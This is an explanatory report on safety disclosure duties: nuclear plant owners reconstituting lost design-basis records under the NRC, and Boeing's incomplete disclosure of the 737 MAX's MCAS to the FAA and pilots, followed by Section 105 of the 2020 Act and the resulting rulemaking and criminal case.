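Engineers filled some gaps in the design records by redoing calculations. Flow, heat and voltage follow known laws, so an engineer who knows the pipe dimensions and pump performance can work out the flow without the original calculation. One utility built detailed models of its fluid systems instead of replacing lost calculations one at a time, and found several design problems that it classed as potentially high-risk while building them.

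Utilities filled other gaps with test results, where GE told the team the basis for much of its own design work could be found. They compared their assumptions with startup tests and routine checks, and one used data from a lightning strike that had cut off its outside power. If no document turned up, GE could also ask the original designers and file their consensus as the record. It warned utilities to do this soon, while the designers were still working.

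Owners listed what they could not recover as open items. Several ranked these by risk because they had too many to treat each one urgently. Imbro's team wanted owners to replace missing documents that supported a plant's operating limits, and those that operators would need in a hurry, but it did not think every lost calculation needed replacing. For example, an owner could reanalyze a sample of pipe supports and, if those had ample margin, leave the rest until someone wanted to modify one. The team also argued that a missing document alone did not make a system unfit for use, since some plants had already shut down needlessly over paperwork.

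One utility estimated that each finished document would take 1,500 staff hours and cost about $300,000, including checks in the plant and replacing important calculations. The programs planned between 18 and 84 documents each, or about $5 million to $25 million per program at that price. This range is crude because the documents varied a lot in depth. They also varied in quality. Most utilities accepted old calculations because they existed, without checking their assumptions or methods. One utility produced good documents, but its designers did not seem to use them, as they had played no part in writing them.

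### The voluntary years

The NRC at first left the decision to the owners. The industry's association issued guidelines in 1990 for collecting existing information, but they did not call for redoing missing analyses. In a policy statement of August 1992, the agency's Commission wrote that owners should not modify a plant without clearly understanding its design basis. It added that every owner should assess its own records and be able to show from calculations or test data that the plant matched its design basis. The Commission believed that existing rules covered the subject, so the statement set out expectations without creating a new duty.

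In the statement, the NRC also promised to send all owners a letter asking them to describe their programs. When it published a draft in 1993, all but one of the commenters called the letter unnecessary, and the agency dropped the plan. During the same years, the agency also cut back on the large design inspections that had exposed the problem, partly because of the burden on owners. The NRC's *Request for Information Pursuant to 10 CFR 50.54(f)* (1996) recounts this history and concludes that the voluntary efforts "have not been effective in all cases".

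Owners also had a reason not to search thoroughly, because they had to report any condition outside the design basis, and some feared that outsiders would take a long list of reports as a sign of a badly run plant.

### Millstone and the letters of October 1996

The problems that ended the voluntary approach came to light in 1995 at Millstone in Connecticut. The safety report for Millstone Unit 1 assumed a delay before workers moved fuel from the reactor to the storage pool, because fuel fresh from a reactor gives off a lot of heat, which declines with time. The NRC found that the owner had moved fuel before the delay was over, without the engineering analyses to justify it. The owner had also used extra cooling arrangements for the pool that nobody had analyzed or approved. The agency described this as "careless disregard" of its requirements.

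Inspectors then found mismatches at Millstone's other two units and at two more New England plants, Haddam Neck and Maine Yankee. At Millstone Unit 3, some protective relays had the wrong settings. At Haddam Neck, the sizing calculations for the station batteries did not agree with the safety report. Maine Yankee's owner had calculated the peak accident pressure inside the containment building by assuming a starting pressure of 2 psi above atmospheric. The plant's operating limits allowed 3 psi, and at that starting pressure the calculated peak exceeded the building's design pressure. Each number looked reasonable by itself, so to see the conflict, someone had to know that the accident analysis depended on the operating limit.

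These findings, the NRC (1997) explained, led it to write to the owners of all US nuclear power plants. The letters of October 9, 1996 gave each owner 120 days to answer, under oath, with:

- a description of how it controlled the plant's design and configuration;
- its grounds for concluding that procedures reflected the design basis;
- its grounds for concluding that the equipment matched the design basis;
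- its methods for finding, correcting and reporting problems;
- an assessment of how well all of this worked.

An owner without a reconstitution program had to explain why. The duty began when the letter arrived, whether or not the owner knew of a problem, and the owner had to give its grounds for confidence as well as the facts. The NRC also offered owners that voluntarily searched for departures from their safety reports two years without fines for what they found, but these owners could face higher fines for whatever inspectors found afterward.

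### What the searches turned up

The NRC concluded from the replies that every owner had a program for maintaining its design basis. It then checked this with about 70 design and engineering inspections between January 1997 and August 1999, including especially detailed ones at 21 sites (Travers 2000, *Completion of Staff Followup Activities Related to Adequacy and Availability*). Most of the systems that inspectors examined could perform their functions, but the design-related inspections led to ten serious enforcement actions. The most serious was against the D.C. Cook plant in Michigan, for systemic failures in design control, testing and the correction of problems. The NRC added a design inspection every two years at each site.

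Reports of design-basis problems rose from 194 in 1995 to 563 in 1997, according to the NRC's *Causes and Significance of Design-Basis Issues at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (2000). The count rose with the hours inspectors spent at a plant; the plants had not suddenly become worse. Of the 20 plants that reported nothing in 1997, 13 had received less than the median amount of inspection. Plants that reported more after a thorough inspection often got a lower engineering rating, so the owners' earlier fear had some basis.

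Part of the increase came from a broad reading of "design basis". In a 2000 draft guide, *Guidance and Examples for Identifying 10 CFR 50.2 Design Bases*, the NRC acknowledged that its staff had not applied the definition consistently.

The NRC's analysts screened 449 of the 1997 reports and judged 22% of them potentially significant for risk. They excluded the other 114, on earthquakes and fire, because methods for estimating those risks were too uncertain. Few of the problems were serious, but three of the five events that brought plants measurably closer to core damage that year involved the design basis. Design errors dating from the original licensing contributed to the problems in 70% of the 1997 reports. Finding the original reasoning would not have been enough in those cases, because the reasoning or its execution had been wrong from the start.

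The most thorough check took place at Millstone Unit 3. After the owner reviewed 88 systems, the NRC required an independent contractor to verify the work. Callan (1998), in *Remaining Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 3*, put the contractor's effort at about 160,000 engineering-hours, or roughly 80 people working for a year. The contractor examined 15 of the systems in detail and the others less fully or not at all. By late May 1998 it had found 18 departures from the design or licensing requirements and 580 minor errors, none of which would have disabled a safety system. The owner had already corrected what it found in its own review, so these counts reflect the plant's condition after those repairs more than its condition before them.

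### What recalculation could not recover

Reconstitution worked as well as it did because the lost reasons had once existed and engineers could often derive them again from known physics. Both advantages may be missing for an AI model. Even with them, a new calculation can show that a design is adequate without showing why the designer chose it. In Imbro's example, designers made a heat exchanger large enough to cool the reactor for refueling within 24 hours, to shorten expensive outages. An engineer who recalculated only what safety required would find the exchanger oversized and might treat the extra capacity as spare. Imbro's team therefore wanted the records to include commercial reasons too. In some systems those reasons had set the tightest limits, and an engineer who unknowingly violated one of those limits could impair the system in an emergency.

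Testing is limited in a different way, because a plant cannot reproduce the rarest events it must survive. Some utilities did not plan to replace missing proof that equipment would withstand an earthquake, especially if old letters indicated that someone had once done the analysis. Imbro's team warned that utilities might never confirm some of those requirements.

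## The 737 MAX and the 2020 duty to inform the certifier

During development of the 737 MAX, Boeing made one flight-control function far more powerful without clearly telling key engineers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Those engineers still lacked the important facts about the airplane when the FAA approved it in 2017. Boeing had those facts in its files, unlike the owners of older nuclear plants, who had lost track of facts about their own designs. The flight-control function contributed to the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

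Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Section 105 sets out what an airliner's designer must tell the FAA. It covers companies applying for a *type certificate* (the FAA's approval of a design) and companies that already hold one.

### How one faulty sensor could push the nose down

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. This changed how the airplane handled at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. FAA standards therefore require the control column to feel heavier as the airplane approaches a stall. On the MAX, the engine housings produced extra lift ahead of the airplane's center of gravity, which made it easier to pull the nose up further.

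Boeing corrected this with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor showed a high angle of attack, MCAS automatically tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

Boeing first designed MCAS for hard turns at high speed. It could move the stabilizer by only 0.55 degrees, and only if a second instrument also registered the strong forces of such a turn. In 2016, after early test flights, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where the stabilizer has to move further. For a stabilizer angle θ and an airspeed *v*, the force on the tail is roughly

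*F* = *k* · *v*² · θ

where *k* depends on the density of the air and the size of the stabilizer. At half the speed, the same force takes four times the angle. Boeing raised the *authority* of MCAS, meaning how far it could move the stabilizer in one activation, to 2.5 degrees. Low-speed stalls do not involve strong turning forces, so Boeing also removed the requirement for the second instrument. From then on, one angle-of-attack sensor could trigger MCAS by itself. The airplane has two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on any given flight.

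Each activation lasted a little over nine seconds. Pilots could interrupt it with switches on the control column that move the stabilizer back, but if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again. A working sensor's reading falls as the nose comes down, whereas a faulty one can keep showing a high angle however far the nose drops. If the pilots undo *c* degrees of each movement, then after *n* activations the stabilizer has moved

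total = *n* × (2.5 − *c*)

A crew that undoes 1.5 degrees each time is 1 degree out after one activation and 4 degrees out after four.

In both accidents, the faulty data also caused a persistent stall warning and made the two pilots' displays show different airspeeds and altitudes, according to the FAA's summary of the investigations in the Federal Register (2024). On the Ethiopian flight, the difference in airspeeds also stopped the autothrottle from working. The engines stayed at takeoff power, and the airplane's high speed made it harder to control.

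### What reached the FAA and what did not

The investigations generally found that Boeing had not adequately disclosed the increase from 0.55 to 2.5 degrees or the extension to low speed. They also found that its safety assessments considered the danger of a single activation but not of repeated ones.

The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in June 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but that key certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training said they did not. An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, had found in October 2019 that information about MCAS reached disconnected groups in fragments, which made its importance hard to recognize. The panel thought that if FAA specialists had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have required an issue paper, the FAA's formal method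 for working through an unresolved design question.

Delegation made it harder to say who had informed whom. Congress has encouraged the FAA to delegate approval work to manufacturers' employees (Elias, 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*). At Boeing, these employees belong to a unit with an *organization designation authorization* (ODA), which lets them make some findings on the FAA's behalf. One group of Boeing employees could therefore submit a safety assessment to another group, who received it as the FAA's delegates.

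### One failure in a billion hours

A *system safety assessment* is an analysis of how a system can fail, how likely each failure is and how severe its effects are. The FAA's basic rule is that the worse the effect of a failure, the rarer the failure must be. The Federal Register notice describes a scale that many designers use, with limits per flight hour:

| Severity | Effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
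|---|---|---|
| Minor | Little effect on safety | No limit for airliners |
| Major | Less capability, or a crew less able to cope | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, a crew too burdened to be relied on, or serious or fatal injury to a person other than the crew | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | 1 in a billion |

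The catastrophic limit comes from a rough calculation. Regulators started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed about a tenth of those accidents to failed systems. They then assumed that an airliner might have 100 different catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the allowance equally:

(10⁻⁶ × 0.1) / 100 = 10⁻⁹

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no test program can confirm such a figure directly. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of the parts and the ways those failures can combine. Suppose a sensor gives a dangerously high reading once in 100,000 hours. A system that depends on this sensor alone fails with probability 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is acceptable if the result is major but 10,000 times too high if it is catastrophic. If two independent sensors must both fail during the same one-hour flight, the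 probability is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, which is low enough.

The severity rating can therefore determine how many sensors a design needs. Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major, assuming pilots would recognize the problem and correct it promptly. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, reported in September 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabilizer's movement but not the sensor failure behind it or the resulting warnings and conflicting displays. The investigations of the certification concluded that the rating should have been catastrophic, so even a correct calculation based on Boeing's rating could lead to the approval of an unsafe design.

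The MAX's service record fell far short of the standard. At the permitted rate, about 0.002 failures would be expected in two million flight hours, a generous estimate of what the worldwide fleet had flown by March 2019. After the first crash, an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime.

### What section 105 requires

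The FAA's *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information*, an interim notice of March 2026, reproduces the Act's five categories of safety critical information. In shortened form, they are:

- automatic control: the design and operational details, intended functions and failure modes of any system that, without a command from the pilots, operates a safety critical control function or otherwise changes the flight path or airspeed;
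- autopilot and autothrottle: the same details for these two systems, plus how they show pilots which mode they are in;
- severe failures: any failure or operating condition that the company "anticipates or has concluded" would be hazardous or catastrophic;
- software-dependent handling: any adverse handling quality that would break the rules if software did not correct it;
- safety assessments: a system safety assessment for the automatic systems above, and for any other part whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

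These categories mix different kinds of duty. The automatic-control category requires a statement of behavior. The duty to report severe failures depends on what the company already believes. The safety assessment category is in effect a duty to investigate, because a company must do an assessment before it can submit one. Airliner designers, however, have had to analyze major and catastrophic failures since 1970. The category on software-dependent handling comes closest to requiring design rationale because it covers why the software is there. A company could satisfy the other four without explaining why it chose one sensor instead of two.

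The company must send the information to the FAA "notwithstanding a delegation", which the FAA interprets to mean that new submissions must go to the agency itself and not to its delegates at the manufacturer. It must also disclose newly discovered information and any change in the design or analysis that would "materially alter" what it submitted before.

Congress also required the FAA to set several milestones during certification at which it checks whether a change has made a system "novel or unusual". This matters because the FAA writes a *special condition*, a rule for one design, when its ordinary standards do not adequately cover a new feature. Without later checks, a system that looked familiar at the start could change substantially and keep its original classification.

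Section 105(c) separately covers modified versions of existing airliners, such as the MAX. It appears as a note to the U.S. Code's *Type certificates, production certificates, airworthiness certificates, and design and production organization certificates*. The FAA must revise its procedures so that an applicant starts with a single document disclosing all new systems and all intended changes to existing ones "then known to such applicant". The applicant may make further changes later. Another section of the Act requires the FAA to form a team for each new airliner application, with experts in areas such as flight controls, software, human factors and pilot training. Together, the document and the team address the problem of separate groups each receiving only fragments of the information.

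Under Section 105, a company that knowingly violates the disclosure requirements, or the related requirement on pilots' manuals, also faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. In setting the amount, the FAA must consider how long the company knew the information without disclosing it. People who knowingly make false statements about the five categories on a company's behalf can also face civil penalties, and the FAA must revoke any airline transport pilot certificate they hold. The maximum fine per violation is less than 1% of the 2019 list price of one 737 MAX 8. The power to deny or revoke a type certificate, which the Act leaves intact, is a far greater threat to a manufacturer.

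### The 2024 proposal and the facts a company "knows"

The Act left the form and timing of disclosure to the FAA, which proposed a rule in January 2024. An applicant would submit a certification plan with its application, showing how and on what schedule it intends to meet the design standards. It would have to submit the safety critical information within one year of applying or six months before its desired approval date, whichever comes first. The FAA judged it too early to require this information with the application because much of the design may not exist yet. After submitting the information, the applicant would have three business days from discovery to disclose anything that materially changes its submission.

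The FAA's example of such a discovery is an error in a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to work out how separate failures could combine. A change would count as material if it might affect the evidence that the airplane meets a rule, an assumption behind the certification, or the FAA's decision about which work to delegate. The last criterion would matter for a case like MCAS, since the FAA can hardly delegate sensibly if it does not know that a system has become more dangerous.

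Companies that already hold certificates would have 90 days from the rule's effective date to submit safety critical information for each model, and three business days for later discoveries. The first submission would cover only information that is "known" and that the FAA does not already have. In its explanation, the FAA attributes knowledge to a company if any of these people has it:

- an FAA designee, including the company's ODA staff;
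- a current manager, including a program, project, risk or safety manager who supervises nobody;
- a responsible agent of the company;
- an employee with authority over, or involvement in, certification activities.

This list is much broader than the rule that applied to Babcock & Wilcox in 1977, which required the company to notify the regulator only when a director or responsible officer had the information. Now a fact known to a fairly junior engineer working on certification could count as known to the company. The list still leaves out some people, such as a supplier's engineer who might understand a component better than anyone at the airplane manufacturer but is neither the manufacturer's employee nor its responsible agent. The list also appears only in the explanation of the proposed regulation. The regulation's text has just the word "known", so a company contesting a fine could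 argue about how much weight the explanation deserves.

With this limit, the FAA does not intend to make holders re-evaluate all their safety critical information for approved designs or interview past employees. That reduces the work needed for the first submission and lets companies send urgent facts without waiting for a long review, but it also means a company with poor records has less to disclose. The NRC's 1996 letters, by contrast, required nuclear plant owners to answer even if they knew of no problem. The FAA's proposal would leave an old airliner design unexamined unless someone already knew of a problem.

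Holders would also be exempt from resubmitting information they had already given to an ODA unit authorized to receive it, because the FAA does not read the Act's wording on delegation as retroactive. An assessment that one part of a manufacturer gave to another before the rule took effect could therefore count as known to the FAA, even if no FAA employee had read it.

The FAA expects the proposal's costs to be minimal because existing rules already require most of the information. For about half a century, manufacturers have had to report listed failures and defects, usually within 24 hours, and ODA holders must report conditions that could make an airplane unsafe. Yet the Federal Register notice cites a congressional finding that Boeing did not clearly relay important information about the MAX because it was not required to. These points can both be right if the older rules covered the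 information but let companies scatter it among many documents and recipients. In that case, the proposal mainly adds the "safety critical" label, the deadlines and direct submission to the FAA.

### Applying the duties to MCAS

The table shows how the Act's duties and the proposed deadlines would have applied had they existed when Boeing developed the MAX.

| Date | Event | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Boeing applies to amend the 737's certificate | List known new systems and intended changes in one document |
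| 2013 | MCAS is still the high-speed version, limited to 0.55 degrees | Submit the five categories of information within a year of applying |
| 2016 | Boeing extends MCAS to low speed and 2.5 degrees | Disclose the change within three business days |
| 2017 | The FAA approves the airplane | As a certificate holder, keep disclosing discoveries within three business days |

The first submission would have described the milder version of MCAS. Even if it was complete and honest, it could have left the FAA with an outdated picture three years later, so the duty to report changes would have mattered more. It is not clear exactly when the three days would have begun, because engineers try out many ideas that never reach the final airplane, and the FAA does not want reports of speculative ones. The FAA's interim notice recommends disclosing a change once it is more likely than not to become part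 of the design. By that test, Boeing would have had to report the new version of MCAS in 2016, about a year before approval.

The automatic-control category fits MCAS well. It would have required Boeing to tell the FAA about the system's 2.5-degree limit, its activation conditions, its dependence on one sensor and its restart after five seconds. An engineer could have worked out from those details that a stuck sensor could drive the stabilizer further and further. But someone would still have had to do that reasoning, because a list of functions can be accurate even if nobody has considered how they interact.

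Under the 2020 duty, Boeing would have had to disclose earlier, in its first submission, that the MAX needed MCAS to meet handling standards. That might have prompted closer attention to the system from the start. The FAA gives MCAS as an example of software that an aircraft's handling depends on, alongside software on the Boeing 777 that helps control the nose. According to the majority staff of the House transportation committee, Boeing employees had discussed in 2013 whether presenting MCAS as a new function would increase the certification and training work. A duty to disclose the reason for the software would have made it harder to present MCAS as a small extension of something familiar.

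MCAS did not operate while the autopilot was on, so the category covering autopilots and autothrottles would probably not have included it. But that category would have included the autothrottle's failure when the two airspeed readings differed, which added to the Ethiopian crew's difficulties.

The duty to report severe failures is the least certain to have helped. Boeing had rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major, one step below hazardous, so by its own rating it had nothing to report for that case. But some employees had seen warning signs. The House staff found that in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an uncommanded activation and considered the result catastrophic. FAA guidance assumed a response within four seconds. In 2015 an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In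 2016 another employee did not consider repeated activations a safety issue, except that a pilot who fought the system could end up with the airplane badly out of trim.

The people involved in these exchanges might well have fallen within the FAA's definition of whose knowledge counts, but what they knew is less clear. The test pilot had observed a dangerous result, the engineer had only asked a question, and the third employee had described the fatal mechanism while denying that it was a safety problem. Neither the Act nor the proposal specifies whether a company "has concluded" that a failure would be catastrophic when one of its pilots thinks so but its formal assessment disagrees.

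Under the safety-assessment category, the FAA's own engineers would have received the analysis. They could have challenged the assumption that pilots would respond correctly, and they might have noticed that the analysis considered only one activation. Finding an omission is harder than checking a calculation, because the reader must think of a scenario the writer left out. The Act makes reviewers more likely to find omissions by bringing in more kinds of specialist, including experts on human factors.

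Direct disclosure would therefore probably have kept the FAA from approving this version of MCAS, provided the right people read it. The FAA later required corrections close to what those readers might have asked for. MCAS now compares the readings from both sensors and shuts off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates once for each high-angle event, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column.

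### Reviews since the Act and the unfinished rule

A second inspector general report, in February 2021, found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident. It also faulted the agency's guidance on integrating new technology into existing models. The inspector general made 14 recommendations, many of them about the FAA's own procedures and its oversight of delegates. A manufacturer's duty to disclose cannot fix problems in those areas by itself, as was already clear from the 2016 change, which the FAA's flight-test staff knew about.

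An expert panel that the Act created reviewed Boeing's safety culture and its ODA unit, and reported in February 2024. It found that Boeing's reorganization of the unit had reduced opportunities to interfere with or retaliate against employees doing the FAA's work, but thought retaliation was still possible, particularly through decisions about pay and layoffs. Retaliation matters under the proposed rule because what ODA staff know counts as the company's knowledge, and an employee who fears for their job may never write down the doubt that would start the three-day clock.

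Two trade groups, the Aerospace Industries Association and the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, asked for another 90 days to comment on the proposed rule so that their members could review it and coordinate their responses. The FAA extended the comment period by 45 days, to May 9, 2024, according to its *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information; Extension of Comment Period* (2024).

The proposal had not become a final rule by September 15, 2026, nearly six years after Congress passed the Act. The FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* (2026), updated that day, lists no final rule on safety critical information. The agency has relied on interim notices since November 2023. One of these, *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2025), lapsed on March 17, 2026, and the agency issued its replacement, N 8110.120, a week later.

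The new notice shows applicants how to label safety critical information in their certification plans and includes a matrix matching the five categories to existing design standards. It also explains how to update the information at milestones and notes that the FAA revised the system safety assessment standards in August 2024. Its policy guidance covers only applicants, and the FAA states that the notice's contents "do not have the force and effect of law". A manufacturer that ignores the notice must still meet the older certification and defect-reporting rules.

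The delay also makes the Act's penalties harder to use. Section 105 directs the FAA to require disclosure "in such form, manner, or time" as the agency chooses, and sets penalties for companies that knowingly violate the disclosure requirements. Until the FAA finishes the rule, the three-day deadline is not binding, so a company accused of late disclosure could reasonably argue that no specific deadline applied.

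## What 737 MAX pilots were not told, before and after the 2020 Act

Even a finished rule on safety critical information would require disclosure to the FAA rather than to pilots. Pilots learn about their airplane from manuals and training, and both can omit information that the FAA has received.

### How a pilot learns what an airplane does

The maker must supply an *airplane flight manual* with every airliner. Under 14 CFR 25.1581, the manual must contain operating limits, procedures and performance data, plus any other information pilots need to operate the airplane safely because of its design or handling. The FAA approves the required parts.

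The manufacturer's *flight crew operations manual* describes for pilots how each system works, and many airlines adapt it into their own manuals. A companion booklet, the quick reference handbook, has checklists for use in flight.

For each new aircraft model, the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group forms a Flight Standardization Board, which publishes a report on the minimum training pilots need. For pilots who already fly an older version, the board sets a level of "differences training" from A to E. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, explains the scale. At level A, a pilot may only have to read some highlighted pages, with no test. Level B adds a lecture or computer lesson and a test. Level E requires a full flight simulator or the airplane itself.

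Boeing wanted no more than 16 hours of level B training for the MAX, so that 737 pilots could switch to it without simulator sessions. In May 2013 the chief project engineer listed an autopilot change that came with MCAS among the risks to that goal.

### How MCAS dropped out of the manuals

In 2012 Boeing considered a cockpit light to show that MCAS had failed. It dropped the idea because the existing light for speed trim, an older function that also moves the stabilizer automatically, would cover MCAS too. In 2013, employees discussing how to present MCAS recorded a worry in a company database: "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost". The cost would come from changes to manuals and training. They proposed looking into dropping the name MCAS, but kept it for internal use and planned to describe the function to outsiders as an addition to speed trim.

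Boeing told at least one airline about MCAS. In July 2014, Boeing technical pilot Mark Forkner and a colleague gave Southwest Airlines a 75-page presentation with two slides on the system, which was then still the weaker version. The information did not reach Southwest's MAX pilots.

On the morning of March 30, 2016, the program's leaders approved the stronger, low-speed version of MCAS. About three hours later, Forkner emailed an FAA official asking to remove MCAS from the operations manual and training material. He wrote that it was "completely transparent to the flight crew", meaning that pilots would not notice it, and that it worked only far outside normal flight. The official did not know MCAS had been redesigned and agreed. The committee's staff could not establish whether Forkner knew about the redesign. In January 2017 he also asked the FAA to delete MCAS from the tables of differences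 between the MAX and older 737s, and it no longer appeared in the board's report.

In December 2018, after the first crash, Boeing told the FAA that these removals had violated no rules. In its own review in early 2019, the FAA also found no breach of its rules. If both were right, the rules allowed a manufacturer not to tell pilots about a function that could repeatedly push the plane's nose down.

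Boeing's manuals also described an alert that did not work on more than 80% of the MAX fleet. The alert was supposed to activate when the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but because of a software mistake, it worked only if the airline had also bought an optional display. Boeing knew this by August 2017 but put off the fix until 2020. It drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. In August 2018, it produced a manual for Lion Air that described and pictured a working alert.

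### Whether the procedure was enough

Boeing argued that pilots did not need to know about MCAS because they already knew what to do if the stabilizer moved when it shouldn't. Whatever the cause, pilots follow the "runaway stabilizer" checklist and switch off the motor that moves it. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the House committee that the company tried not to give pilots more information than was useful.

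The argument has a precedent in the nuclear procedures adopted after Three Mile Island, which also let operators act on symptoms without first finding the cause. But such a procedure works only if people can recognize the symptom, and Boeing's critics thought that pilots could not be relied on to do so when MCAS failed. Indonesian investigators wrote that a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake its movements for ordinary speed trim, although MCAS moved the stabilizer faster. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, testified that the signs of an MCAS failure differed significantly from those of a runaway stabilizer, which slowed diagnosis. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) compared the two accident flights with an earlier Lion Air flight on which MCAS had also activated wrongly, and found that the three crews responded differently from one another and that none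 responded as Boeing had assumed.

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on November 6, 2018, that listed symptoms and referred pilots to the existing checklist without naming MCAS. The FAA issued an emergency order the next day, after removing a reference to MCAS that its staff had included in a draft. The FAA's administrator later explained that an unfamiliar name could have confused pilots in an emergency. On November 10, after many airlines had asked for more information, Boeing sent them a technical description of MCAS, which most MAX crews had never heard of.

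At a meeting later that month, Boeing officials told the Allied Pilots Association, the union for American Airlines pilots, that a trained pilot was part of the system and in effect served as its backup. A union official replied that the Lion Air pilots "didn't even know the damn system was on the airplane". MAX pilots wanted to know about software that could take control away from them, not about every line of code.

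The Ethiopian Airlines crash came four months after airlines had received both the checklist, which repeated the procedure, and the description, so the two together were not enough to prevent it. Endsley faulted the FAA's order mainly for not requiring training on MCAS.

Boeing still defended the omission in a January 2019 letter to the FAA. That October, its chief engineer for commercial airplanes told the committee that pilots did want more information and that Boeing would add it to the operations and training manuals. Section 105 of the 2020 Act directs the FAA to ensure that pilots' manuals describe automatic flight-control systems like MCAS and give procedures for when they fail.

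### The criminal case

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, with the FAA as the alleged victim. According to the settlement, two Boeing technical pilots had deceived the agency's Aircraft Evaluation Group about MCAS, interfering with its work on the MAX training report. Prosecutors also alleged that Boeing had left essential details out of manuals and training materials (JURIST, *DOJ announces multi-billion dollar settlement with Boeing over 737 MAX*, 2021). In a statement quoted by Inside Defense, Boeing attributed the case to two former employees' "intentional failure to inform" the evaluation group about changes to MCAS.

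The settlement was a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors would drop the charge if Boeing met certain conditions for three years. Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion. PubKGroup breaks this down into $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, about a tenth of the total. Forkner stood trial separately on fraud charges, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022.

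Shortly before the three years ended, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX, bringing new scrutiny of Boeing. In May 2024 prosecutors accused the company of breaking the agreement by failing to make promised changes to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed that July to plead guilty, Fortune (2024) reported. The plea deal collapsed when Judge Reed O'Connor did not approve it, according to Fortune (2025).

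The government and Boeing reached a new agreement on May 29, 2025, this time not to prosecute. Boeing committed to pay $1.1 billion and take remedial measures. The Justice Department maintained in the agreement that Boeing had obtained the FAA's training decision by fraud, using "incomplete and inaccurate information about MCAS". O'Connor dismissed the charge that November. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that he said he had no authority to reject the deal, though in his view it "fails to secure the necessary accountability".

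The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, rejected the families' challenge on March 31, 2026. Their lawyer complained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the court had called their objections premature in 2023 and now called them too late. In May the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). The criminal case had ended without a conviction more than five years after the charge.

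The prosecution gave manufacturers a reason to be honest with the FAA, but it did not establish a duty to inform pilots. If Boeing had told the training group everything and it had still agreed to leave MCAS out, prosecutors could not have brought this charge, and pilots still would not have been told about MCAS.

### A cockpit door that opens by design

The Alaska Airlines accident on January 5, 2024 revealed another feature that pilots did not know about. When a panel blew out over Oregon and the cabin lost pressure, the locked cockpit door flew open and hit the lavatory door. Airways reported that a flight attendant shut the cockpit door on the third try.

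The door had worked as Boeing intended. If the cabin loses air faster than the cockpit, the higher pressure in the cockpit pushes on the door with a force of

*F* = Δ*p* × *A*

where Δ*p* is the difference in pressure and *A* is the area of the door. A door measuring 2 feet by 6 feet has an area of 1,728 square inches, so each pound per square inch of difference adds 1,728 pounds of force. If the door bursts open, the pressures even out before the load can damage the surrounding structure.

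Boeing knew that the 737 MAX 9's cockpit door was designed to open during a sudden loss of pressure. The FAA's certification staff probably knew too, because designers must show that floors and partitions can withstand such a loss. The pilots and flight attendants did not know, and the manual did not mention it. Paddle Your Own Kanoo's *Cockpit Door On 737MAX-9 Was Designed to Rip Open* (2024) quotes NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy as saying, "They were not informed." A pilot who sees a locked security door burst open could reasonably suspect an intruder or wider structural damage. This crew also struggled to communicate over the noise, but landed safely.

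Boeing added the explanation to its operations manual eight days after the accident, according to the accident summary *B39M, en-route, Beaverton OR USA, 2024*. This suggests that including it earlier would not have been difficult. The NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* also recommends telling airlines about the accident and encouraging hands-on training with oxygen masks, including how to communicate while wearing them.

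The accident happened three years after Congress passed the Act, but the Act's requirement for manuals would not have helped because it covers only automatic flight-control systems. That limit still applies in 2026.

### Smoke from an engine safety device

The MAX's engines, the LEAP-1B model from CFM International, contain a *load reduction device*. If a bird strike badly damages the fan at the front of an engine, the unbalanced fan can shake the airplane hard enough to damage its structure. The device prevents this by separating the fan's rotor from the rest of the engine. But oil can then leak into the air flowing through the engine, and some of that air supplies the cockpit and cabin.

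This happened to two Southwest Airlines flights in 2023, near Havana in March and near New Orleans in December. On the second flight, "acrid white smoke" made it hard for the captain to see the instruments, according to AirlineGeeks' *NTSB Warns of Smoke Risk on Boeing 737 MAX*. The smoke cleared after the first officer pulled the engine's fire switch, which also shuts off the air from that engine. Nobody was hurt on either flight.

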